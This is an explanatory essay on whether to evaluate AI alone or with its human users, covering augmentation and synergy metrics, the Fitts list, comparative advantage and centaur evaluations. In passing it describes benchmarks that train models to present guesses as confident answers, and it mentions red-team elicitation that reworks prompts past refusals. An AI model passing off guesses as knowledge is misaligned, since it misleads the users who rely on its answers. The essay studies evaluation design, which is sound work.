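# Human and AI Strengths, and Whether to Evaluate AI Alone or Together With Its Users

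## Models, AI systems and human-AI systems

Evaluating an AI means giving it tasks and scoring how well it does them. Developers use the scores to improve their products, governments use them to look for dangers, and employers use them to decide what to buy. Many of these tests involve no people, but when AI is used at work, a person such as a doctor or a programmer often decides what to ask it and what to do with the answer.

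Researchers disagree about whether to evaluate AI by itself or together with the people who use it. Underlying this is an older dispute about whether people have advantages that will last however good AI gets. Some think they do, in adaptive learning (getting better at an unfamiliar task through experience), practical judgment (deciding well in a particular case when no rule or score settles what counts as a good answer) and moral responsibility. Others think AI is closing these gaps or has already closed some of them. The two disputes are connected because, if people and AI are good at different things, an AI's score when tested alone may be a poor guide to what a person can do with it.

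"The AI" often means a network in one sentence and a finished product in the next, which makes both disputes hard to follow.

### What goes into the test

A radiologist may look for breast cancer on mammograms with the help of software that marks suspicious spots. This use of AI is ordinary and not new. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on such products from the US medical device regulator, first appeared in 2012.

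The *model* is the trained network itself, without tools, memory or users. It takes in the pixels of a scan and outputs numbers, such as a suspicion score for each patch of the image. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, loads the scan, passes it to the model, applies a threshold for how high a score must be for a patch to be marked, and draws the marks on the screen for the radiologist. For a language model, the harness supplies tools (such as a web browser), memory and instructions. The model and harness together make an *AI system*, which doesn't include any person. Changing the harness can change how the system performs even if the model stays the same. For example, lowering the threshold will generally make the product catch more cancers and raise more false alarms.

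A radiologist and the AI system they use form a *human-AI system*: one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, with the procedure that joins them. The definition includes the procedure because it changes results. The FDA guidance lists several things that can affect how well the clinician does with the software: the size, shape and number of its marks, whether they appear from the start or only at a second reading, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the software looks for. A test of the network alone would not measure these effects.

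*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous and inconsistent. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act, included in *AI Act Documents*, takes a similar approach. It treats models as essential components of AI systems that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. An agent will typically count as an AI system because it has some form of interface.

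It is less clear whether people are part of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, described an AI system as consisting of sensors, an "operational logic" and actuators, the parts that act on the world. It also allowed the sensors and actuators to be human. As Sun and colleagues point out, this means a credit-scoring program is an AI system only together with the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan. Excluding people from the term "AI system" avoids this odd result.

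These boundaries can matter in court. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court found that the fault lay with the developers, not the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

Engineers disagree about what "harness" means. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing: the software that lets a model act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for what runs the agent and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from. An "evaluation harness" is separate software that gives out test questions and grades the answers, and it is not part of the product. Anthropic's guide also makes a point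 that matters more than the wording, which is that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. A good score reported for a model may therefore depend quite a lot on the harness used.

### Capability profiles and the two kinds of evaluation

A *capability profile* is the pattern of tasks on which a person or an AI system does well or badly, which overall scores hide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people from the same pool worked on several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The AI was 73% accurate on both, while the people were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% accurate on the birds, so whether people or the AI did better depended on the task.

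Human and AI strengths can also differ within one task. A radiologist and a software program might both read 85 out of 100 mammograms correctly but misread entirely different ones.

An AI's profile also depends on how the tester prompts it, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing, therefore recommends "capability elicitation". Testers try different prompts and settings to bring out what a trained model can do.

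A *standalone evaluation* tests a model or AI system with no person taking part in the work. For example, the tester runs the mammogram software on scans with known diagnoses and counts how often it marks the right places. In a *team evaluation*, people and an AI system do the task together and the tester scores their joint result. In the mammogram case, radiologists read the scans with the software's marks in front of them, and the tester scores their final readings. The FDA guidance treats the two as separate studies, called "standalone performance assessment" and "clinical performance assessment".

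Some standalone evaluations resemble team evaluations. When a human expert grades an AI's essays, the evaluation is still standalone because the expert takes no part in writing them. Tests of customer-service agents are also standalone when, as Anthropic describes, a second language model plays the customer, because no human takes part in the conversation.

A "human uplift study", as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term, is a team evaluation. It measures how much an AI system improves a user's ability to carry out a task, compared with a status quo such as an internet search.

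### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a tester has scores for the person alone (*H*), the AI system alone (*A*) and the two together (*T*), where higher is better. Two differences between these scores are worth computing.

**Augmentation = *T* − *H***

**Synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)**

Augmentation is the gain over the person working alone. Synergy, which many authors call complementarity, is the gain over whichever partner does better alone.

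Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, the software gets 88 right, and the radiologist using the software gets 85. Augmentation is 85 − 80 = +5, and synergy is 85 − 88 = −3. The radiologist does better with the software than without it, but the software does better still on its own. Both figures accurately describe the same experiment, so a vendor could honestly advertise the +5 while a sceptic published the −3.

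The real experiment with hotel reviews came out in the same way, and the one with birds did not:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (invented) | 80 | 88 | 85 | +5 | −3 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The arithmetic explains some of the pattern. When the person is the better partner, max(*H*, *A*) is just *H*, and the two measures are equal. When the AI is better, synergy equals augmentation minus the AI's lead. In the invented case the lead is 8 points, and 5 − 8 = −3. Synergy can therefore never be larger than augmentation, and the better the AI gets on its own, the more a combination has to gain before it shows any. (Which conditions make that possible is a separate matter.)

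If the hospital could lawfully and safely let the software read scans unattended, the −3 matters, because adding the radiologist means three fewer correct readings in every hundred. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. In that case *A* describes an option the hospital doesn't have, and the number that matters is the +5, which is what the hospital gains by buying the software.

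Synergy also has limits as a standard of success. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it formally, saying that a team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when its total error is smaller than that of either the human or the AI alone. The paper then lists what this definition leaves out. Nobody can compute complementarity until the right answers are known, so it can't help a clinician decide whether to believe the software about a current patient. It is also relative. A person who scores 30 and an AI that scores 35 show synergy if they reach 40 together, even though they are still wrong most of the time. The definition ignores how big the gain is and how much time and attention it took. Because it averages over all the cases, an overall gain can hide a loss for some group of patients.

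The "better partner" can be defined in more than one way. The usual formula, given above, takes whichever partner is better on average. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a harder comparison, which takes the better partner for each case. Suppose that the radiologist, the software or both were right on 95 of the 100 invented scans. The baseline is then 95 instead of 88, and synergy falls from −3 to −10. Ferrario proves that the case-by-case comparison is never more lenient than the usual one. It is less clear whether it is fair, since nobody knows at the time which partner is right.

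Experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, time in minutes or essay grades, so researchers who want to pool their results need a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average), then reduced slightly to correct for overestimation in small samples. If scores in the invented example had a standard deviation of 10 points, an augmentation of +5 would be a *g* of about 0.5, conventionally considered medium, and a synergy of −3 would be a *g* of about −0.3. A positive *g* means that the combination did better than whatever it was compared with.

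Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found augmentation but no synergy on average in *AutoAnalysis*, a pooled analysis. They warn that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale does not make them equivalent for practical decisions. For example, a gain of half a standard deviation in typing speed matters less than a gain of the same size in correct diagnoses.

### What an evaluation is for

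The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to first decide why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision. The purpose may well also affect whether it is best to test a model, an AI system or a human-AI system.

One purpose is to find out whether a system is dangerous. Testers with this aim usually want to know the most the AI could do, so they may rework prompts over many runs to get past refusals and misunderstandings. Whether to include people depends on the danger. If the worry is an agent that breaks into computers without human direction, it is natural to test the AI system alone. If the worry is that a chatbot could help an amateur do something that would otherwise take an expert, the experiment should include amateurs, and an uplift study measures that help directly.

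Deciding whether to deploy a system in a given workplace is a different task. The hospital needs to know how the system typically performs with its own staff and patients, so a record set under ideal conditions is not much use to it. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted a framework called TEVV-Athlon for building assessments around an organisation's own goals. For medical devices, regulators have leaned towards testing people and software together. FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), a joint statement of principles from the US, Canadian and British regulators, calls for a focus on the human-AI team where a person is involved, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". US rules go further for software that marks abnormalities on certain scans, including mammograms, whose makers must show that it improves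 the reader's performance, according to the FDA guidance. This requires augmentation, not synergy, so the invented software, at +5 and −3, could meet the requirement. A firm that plans to let an AI system answer routine emails unsupervised has much less reason to run a team evaluation.

The two purposes can call for different scores even when the AI system and tasks are the same. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%, which is what matters to an attacker who can keep trying. A business that needs the agent to work for every customer cares about the chance that it succeeds all three times, which is about 42%.

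Researchers deciding what to build next need tests that current systems mostly fail, so that there is room to improve, and that they can run again after each change. Anthropic describes such tests as a way for product teams to give researchers a number to optimise. Automated standalone tests suit this well because they are quick to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that automatic grading leads testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they wanted to know. A lab that optimises the mammogram software's solo score will probably raise the 88, but might or might not raise the 85.

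## The case that people and AI have lasting, different strengths

The view that people have lasting advantages over AI builds on the simpler idea that people and machines are good at different things and should divide the work accordingly. That idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence".

### The Fitts list

In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, and nine co-authors wrote a report on the design of air traffic control. They wanted a general way to decide which jobs to give to people and which to machines, and they came up with 11 statements about which does what better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

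| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
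| Inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from particular cases) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Engineers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who took it literally would automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest.

Fitts and his co-authors limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Machines now store and recall large amounts of information very well. The report also said that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. That stopped being true with machine learning, which draws general patterns from examples.

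De Winter and Dodou accept that some of the list's statements are out of date, but they still defend it. They think it captures the main regularity in automation, that engineers automate routine work and leave diagnosis, planning and improvisation to people. That description was reasonable in 2011 but fits less well now that language models do some of the diagnosis and planning.

The list is still a good guide for some physical work. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot shared a task that required controlling both position and force. The pair did best when the person controlled position and the robot controlled force, which is how Fitts would have divided the task. Participants also rated this arrangement as more useful and satisfying than working without help. Position and force are easy to separate, though, and it is much less obvious how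 to divide a diagnosis between a person and an AI.

### Objections to comparing people with machines

In 1963 the psychologist N. Jordan accepted the facts in the list but thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines. To compare them, a designer has to describe human work in terms that also fit a machine. Once the designer has done that, an engineer can generally build a machine that does the job better, so, as Jordan wrote of the human worker, "we do not really need him any more". Fitts had come to a similar conclusion. In 1962 he wrote that failing to build a machine as good as a person at some function "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology, and he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

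This objection implies that human advantages are only the abilities nobody has managed to describe yet, so they may not last. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgment, that nobody can describe mechanically. That might have kept machines from matching those abilities when programmers had to write down how to do a job before a machine could do it. Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, recalls that it took years to write the 500 or so rules in MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood diseases. Experts of the time struggled to put what they knew into words. But neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to describe the skill first.

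Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, made a different complaint, that lists like Fitts's assume a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". An autopilot, for example, changes the pilot's job from flying to watching, so the pilot gets less practice at flying by hand. If the autopilot fails, the pilot who takes over may fly worse than one who never had an autopilot. People's strengths therefore depend partly on which jobs engineers have given to machines.

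Fitts and his co-authors had anticipated some of this. In their report, they warned that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and they urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) later argued more generally that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" the problems with its human operator.

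Dekker and Woods wanted engineers to focus on how to make people and machines work well together rather than on which tasks to give each. De Winter and Dodou complain that engineers can't use theories of this kind to decide whether to automate a given function, and that the theories are hard to test. That seems a fair criticism of the theories, but researchers can test a particular arrangement of people and machines, and there is a tradition of doing so in cognitive systems engineering. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recounts that this field treats a person and an automated aid as a single "joint cognitive system", and human error as a symptom of the system's design. One such error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong.

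### The jagged frontier

The modern version of the view starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. The *frontier* between what AI can and can't do is *jagged* because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with consultants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On tasks inside the frontier, consultants who used AI completed 12.2% more work and were 25.1% faster. On a task just outside it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without AI. This suggests that they couldn't easily tell which side of the frontier a task was on.

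AI has quickly overtaken experts on self-contained tasks with checkable answers. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, but the best models were ahead roughly a year later. Margondai and colleagues list areas where they think people still do better: long projects, unfamiliar problems, physical work, knowing when they might be wrong, and learning from few examples. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts with two hours, but the people scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

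Several of the scores behind this list are out of date. For example, Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which AI systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025, while 62% of human attempts succeeded. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Margondai and colleagues called their paper "a snapshot with a stated expiry" and noted in July 2026 that several gaps had narrowed or closed while they were writing.

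AI's abilities could stay uneven even if all these gaps close. But this alone would not leave people with an advantage, since AI could be better at some tasks than others and still outperform people at all of them.

Togelius makes a stronger case that the difference is permanent. Togelius's answer to when AI will surpass human intelligence is that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". On this view, each kind of intelligence is a vector, like an arrow with a direction and a length, rather than a single quantity. Progress lengthens the AI's arrow, but it will always point in a different direction from the human one because machines aren't humans.

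The geometry doesn't guarantee people a lasting advantage, however, because two kinds of intelligence can differ forever while one of them is better at everything. Suppose human intelligence is an arrow of length 1 and the AI's arrow points 60 degrees away from it. The AI's performance on work that suits people depends on how far its arrow reaches in the human direction, which is its length times the cosine of 60 degrees, or half its length. If the AI's arrow has length 1, it reaches only 0.5, so the person does better. If it has length 3, it reaches 1.5, so the AI does better, although its arrow still points 60 degrees away.

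Memory is one of the clearest differences Togelius describes. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so its harness has to save notes for it to read later. Togelius expects that a system without this limitation would look quite different from today's language models, but doesn't say it would be impossible to build. Instead, Togelius urges researchers to work on other things, "because we want to matter". The difference therefore depends partly on what developers choose to build, and some are already working on continual learning.

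Gonzalez and Malloy (2026), in *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, also call for AI that extends human thinking. They want to combine "machine AI", which gets its performance from large amounts of data, with "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide. For example, cognitive AI might help train machine AI. This is mainly a proposal about what to build, so it is weak evidence that human advantages will last. It also differs from the approach of Togelius, who wants researchers to stop imitating people. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Gonzalez and Heidari, objects that an AI doesn't need to mirror human thinking and its limits to complement it. Imitation that worked too well might even remove some of the differences that make people and AI useful to each other.

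### Learning, judgment and responsibility

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of human and AI strengths that is much like an updated Fitts list. In the table, AI is good at consistent checking, keeping records and auditing large numbers of decisions. People are good at weighing values and clarifying goals, and have the "legitimacy to be held responsible". The table also lists weaknesses, including that people miss routine errors when they are tired and that AI can be confidently wrong. These entries rest on quite different kinds of claim, although the table presents them in the same way.

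The claim that people learn better from little experience is empirical. Margondai and colleagues point out that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times more. An AI system that learned unfamiliar jobs from as few examples as a person needs, and remembered them, would refute the claim. The similar claim that people are better at inductive reasoning has already been refuted since 1951.

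The claim about judgment is partly conceptual. Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what you want from being able to check whether you got it. A hospital that buys mammogram software has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more cancer. Aarti Singh, a machine learning professor quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says that missing a cancer is the worse mistake. How much worse depends on what people value, and a better test score can't settle that, because any score that combines the two mistakes already weights one against the other. Better AI therefore doesn't remove this decision, although a hospital could hand it to an AI. Checking whether a particular reading is right is an ordinary skill, and AI could overtake people at it.

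Gonzalez and colleagues' claim that AI "cannot bear responsibility" is moral and legal, so greater accuracy would not change it. A new law or a change in how people see the moral status of AI might. Responsibility is an odd thing to call a strength, since a patient's ability to sue doesn't make a radiologist's reading more accurate, but it could still be a good reason to keep the radiologist. In the invented mammogram example, adding the radiologist led to three fewer correct readings in every hundred, and a hospital might accept that loss to have someone who answers for the result.

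### Comparative advantage

Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, there is still an argument from the economics of trade for dividing the work between them. Smith (2024) gives a popular version of it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a task if doing it means giving up less of something else than it would for another worker. A worker can have a comparative advantage without being the best at anything.

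For example, imagine a hospital that has 10 hours of AI time and 10 hours of a clerk's time. In an hour the AI can read 100 scans or write 20 letters to patients. The clerk (who has unusual training) can read 5 scans or write 4 letters. The AI is better at both. But an AI that writes one letter gives up 5 scans, while a clerk who writes one gives up only 1.25. The hospital needs 40 letters and wants to read as many scans as it can:

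| Plan | Letters | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI does everything (2 hours on letters, 8 on scans) | 40 | 800 |
| AI does the same, and the clerk reads scans | 40 | 850 |
| AI reads scans for 10 hours, and the clerk writes the letters | 40 | 1,000 |

The clerk is worth 200 extra scans to the hospital, despite writing letters at a fifth of the AI's speed.

This only works because AI time is scarce. If the hospital could get two more hours of it for almost nothing, the AI could write the letters too, and the clerk would add very little. *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange about Smith's essay, centers on this point. The argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a limit on how much computing capacity anyone can build. The exchange leaves open whether such a limit would last, since a society with very capable AI would have good reason to build more capacity.

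The argument also doesn't show that wages will be high. The clerk's 10 hours save 2 hours of AI time, so an hour of the clerk's work is worth at most 12 minutes of the AI's. If AI time costs $100 an hour, the hospital would pay the clerk up to $20 an hour, and that limit drops to $1 if the price of AI time falls to $5. Smith is optimistic about pay, but others disagree. A participant in the discussion of *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* accepts that comparative advantage nearly always applies but says it doesn't matter, because wages can still go to zero. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* goes further and argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions don't hold in a world with strong AI.

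It also doesn't show that people and AI will make better decisions together, because the clerk and the AI never work on the same scan or letter. The hospital could choose the best plan using only standalone tests of how fast each of them does each task.

### From different strengths to testing the team

Gonzalez and colleagues go from their table of strengths to advice on assigning roles, and then to advice on evaluating the team. Spelled out, an argument of this kind runs roughly as follows:

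1. People and AI systems have different capability profiles.
2. The differences will last.
3. So people and AI should divide the work, each doing what suits it best.
4. When they divide the work, they produce a joint result.
5. So evaluations should score the joint result.

Different profiles (1) are easy to find, as the experiment with hotel reviews and bird pictures showed. But they may not mean that people are better at some tasks and AI at others. An AI that outperforms a person by a little on one task and by a lot on another also has a different profile from that person.

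Progress in AI most directly threatens the claim that the differences will last (2). The rest of the argument can hold without that claim for a while. A hospital choosing software this year needs to know about this year's differences, and comparative advantage supports dividing the work even when people are not better at any task, as long as AI time stays scarce.

Dividing the work (3) can fail because handing a case from one partner to the other takes time and loses information. Dividing the work can also change the strengths that justified the division, as Dekker and Woods warned. For some tasks, designers have little basis for choosing who should do them. De Winter and Dodou concede that the Fitts list ignores jobs that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998)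 summarises a 1997 debate among human factors researchers. Two speakers argued that nobody could ever divide work between people and machines rationally, and two others, including Woods, argued against them.

Dividing work between people and AI doesn't always produce a joint result (4) that needs its own test. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses "complementary intelligence" for people and AI working side by side, each on the tasks where it has a comparative advantage. Its example is breast cancer screening with software that flags likely abnormalities. The flags may influence the radiologist's decision, so there is a joint result to measure. If the software instead cleared the obviously normal scans by itself and the radiologist read the others without its help, the hospital could test each alone on its own share and add up the errors.

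The argument for scoring the joint result (5) also assumes that nobody can work out that result from the separate scores. If a hospital could calculate how well a radiologist would do with the software from how well each does alone, a team evaluation would be a waste of money. That calculation might be possible even if people and AI have different strengths. Dekker and Woods's objection gives a better reason to doubt that it is, because if working with a machine changes what people do, their earlier scores may be a poor guide. The criticism of the Fitts list therefore supports team evaluation more than the list does.

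The argument also assumes that a person stays involved. Ferrario and colleagues explain that research on complementarity focuses on the team's performance because, in many uses of AI, the AI gives advice and a person remains accountable for the final decision. This research sets full automation aside, so a firm can't use it to decide whether to keep a person involved.

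## The case for evaluating people and AI together

Some researchers want evaluations to score people and AI together, whether or not people have lasting advantages over AI. They think tests influence what developers build, and therefore whether people stay useful. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve a task jointly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal. Both are position papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, and argue for a view instead of reporting new results.

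The papers differ mainly in their reasons. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue from economics and want human work to stay valuable. Kulveit and colleagues share that aim, but they also think team evaluations would reward "prosocial" abilities, such as asking a partner good questions. This second reason could hold even if the economic one fails, because someone who expects AI to take over most paid work could still want AI that explains itself well and helps people learn.

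Neither paper proposes abolishing standalone evaluations. Kulveit and colleagues say that testing the system by itself is essential for self-driving cars, for example. They object that researchers often treat standalone evaluations as the only ones worth running.

### What a centaur evaluation measures

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains what the organiser of a centaur evaluation has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The rules also limit the person's time and the AI's computing. For a model *i*, the team's performance is

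**Y = fᵢ(K, L)**

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. Economists describe a firm's output in the same way, with *K* for capital and *L* for labour. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone, so a full centaur evaluation provides everything needed to compute both augmentation and synergy.

It also shows how much each extra minute of human time is worth. Imagine that a hospital is choosing between two programs for reading mammograms, and tests each with different amounts of a radiologist's time per scan:

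| Correct readings out of 100 (invented) | Program alone | With 1 minute | With 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| Program Q | 82 | 87 | 94 |

A standalone evaluation favours P, which is also the better choice if the hospital has one minute per scan. With three minutes per scan, Q is better, perhaps because it explains its marks more clearly. Between the first minute and the third, each extra minute adds 3.5 correct readings with Q and 0.5 with P. There may therefore be no single ranking of the two programs. Comparing them this way takes four trials with radiologists, whereas the standalone results in the first column need none.

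### Whether team evaluations would keep people in work

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too much focus on human-like AI is dangerous. When a machine can replace workers, they lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machine. He calls this a trap because, without power, they have little chance of changing the arrangement. If AI instead adds to what people can do, they can still insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson expects this kind of AI to create more value, since it makes new products possible. But he thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate.

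Centaur evaluations are meant to change one of those incentives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that researchers usually consider a problem solved once an AI working alone beats people at it. If labs compete on such tests, they will get better at building AI that works alone. Haupt, quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, concludes, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

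This argument holds only if benchmarks influence what labs build, team benchmarks lead to AI that helps people, and AI that helps people protects their bargaining power.

The last of these is doubtful. If a program helped each radiologist read twice as many scans, a hospital with a fixed number of scans would need half as many radiologists. Whether radiologists gain depends on whether cheaper readings lead to more scans, and a team evaluation doesn't measure that.

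Team benchmarks might not lead to more helpful AI either. A lab can raise a team's score by building a model that does the whole task while the person clicks "accept". Rewarding synergy instead of the raw score creates a different problem, because synergy also rises when the AI gets worse alone. In the earlier mammogram example, the software scored 88 alone and the team scored 85, a synergy of −3. If the developer weakened the software until it only matched the radiologist's 80, and the team still scored 85, synergy would rise to +5 without helping anyone.

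There is some indirect evidence that benchmarks influence research. Kulveit and colleagues cite the report on ImageNet, an image recognition contest that also tested AI alone. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller history. From 1987, funders led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, steered AI research away from debates about the nature of intelligence and towards shared tasks with automatic scoring. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers turned away from neural networks because a rival method, support vector machines, scored better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural translation methods existed in 1997 but took many years to displace statistical ones, which had benefited from years of tuning to the same tests.

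These cases make it plausible that benchmarks affect which methods researchers pursue. But neural networks still overtook other methods once there was enough data and computing power, so the benchmarks may only have delayed them. The cases also involve choosing between methods for the same task, which is different from choosing whether to replace people or help them. A direct test would have some developers optimise how well an AI performs alone and others how well people perform with it, then compare what they built. No such experiment seems to exist.

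Developers also have a reason to help users regardless of benchmarks, since users pay them. Kulveit and colleagues mention that Anthropic, using automatic classification, counted 52% of its models' tasks as augmenting people in 2026, up from 47% in 2025, while most benchmarks still tested AI alone. This is weak evidence, because people can use a product collaboratively even if its developer was aiming for automation, but it suggests that solo benchmarks don't by themselves determine whether developers build AI that augments people.

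### What solo tests leave out

The argument from social abilities depends less on economic predictions. Kulveit and colleagues list several things a good partner does that common benchmarks rarely reward: noticing gaps in its own knowledge, asking clarifying questions, adapting to the other person's expertise and goals, giving explanations the other person can use, and helping them learn.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses gets a quarter of a point on average, while one that answers "I don't know" gets nothing. A lab that trains for the test is therefore training the model to present guesses as answers. Someone working with the model would often prefer "I don't know", because they could then look up the answer.

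Testers could fix some of this without recruiting anyone. They could take points off for wrong answers, or include ambiguous questions and check whether the model responds with a clarifying question. Teaching is harder to test this way, because testers eventually have to see what a person who has used the AI system can do without it.

Another argument is that the user and the model change each other's performance. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, point out that a model's answers depend on what the user asks and has said earlier, while the user's expertise affects how they use the answers. They conclude that nobody can cleanly divide the credit between the two, so researchers should examine the pair as one system. Most benchmarks instead score a single response to a single prompt.

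Lepine and colleagues studied people who used a language model to value a company. People who used more of the model's material generally did better work. The benefit was smaller when the model's responses were incoherent, when the conversation jumped between too many subtasks, and when the information was far from what the user already knew. They suggest that an AI that tries to help by introducing new ideas may make the work worse. This complicates Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to reward AI that stimulates curiosity and exploration. Both could be right if exploration helps people learn but slows down the current task. The findings come from regressions on how participants used the model, so they may partly reflect differences between the participants.

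Uplift studies, which test whether AI could help someone do harm, already evaluate people and AI together. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI safety research should focus on measuring this kind of uplift. Kulveit and colleagues consider these studies a good precedent and say that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks.

Evaluating AI alone could also overestimate its risks, because a model might answer dangerous questions correctly and still add little to what a user could find online. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that measured how much AI helps people with such tasks. In biology, OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. A 2026 study with newer models found that 57 novices were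 about four times as accurate with AI. The tasks and participants differed, so better models don't explain the whole difference. In both studies, the researchers had to include people to learn how much the AI helped.

### How to build a team evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues propose three groups of metrics:

| Group | What testers would measure |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality and novelty of the results, time and resources used, stability across conditions |
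| Human-centric outcomes | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Effort spent on communication, mutual understanding, response to the partner's needs, recovery from mistakes |

The second group would catch problems that the first misses. For example, a programmer might finish faster with AI but learn nothing, or accept code without understanding it. The second group would also penalise a model that does all the work while the person only clicks "accept".

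However, more metrics give developers more ways to make a product look good. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the weights should depend on the kind of collaboration. They would emphasise smooth turn-taking when a programmer and an AI write code together in real time, but errors caught and sustained attention when a person supervises an AI's decisions. The organiser would need to fix the weights before seeing any results.

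Some of these qualities are hard to measure at scale. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have good questionnaires for trust and mental effort, and can watch people work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these methods don't suit a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Such a leaderboard would need measures computed from logs. Somebody would have to check that these measures are valid, for example that a log-based measure of trust tracks trust, before labs start optimising for them.

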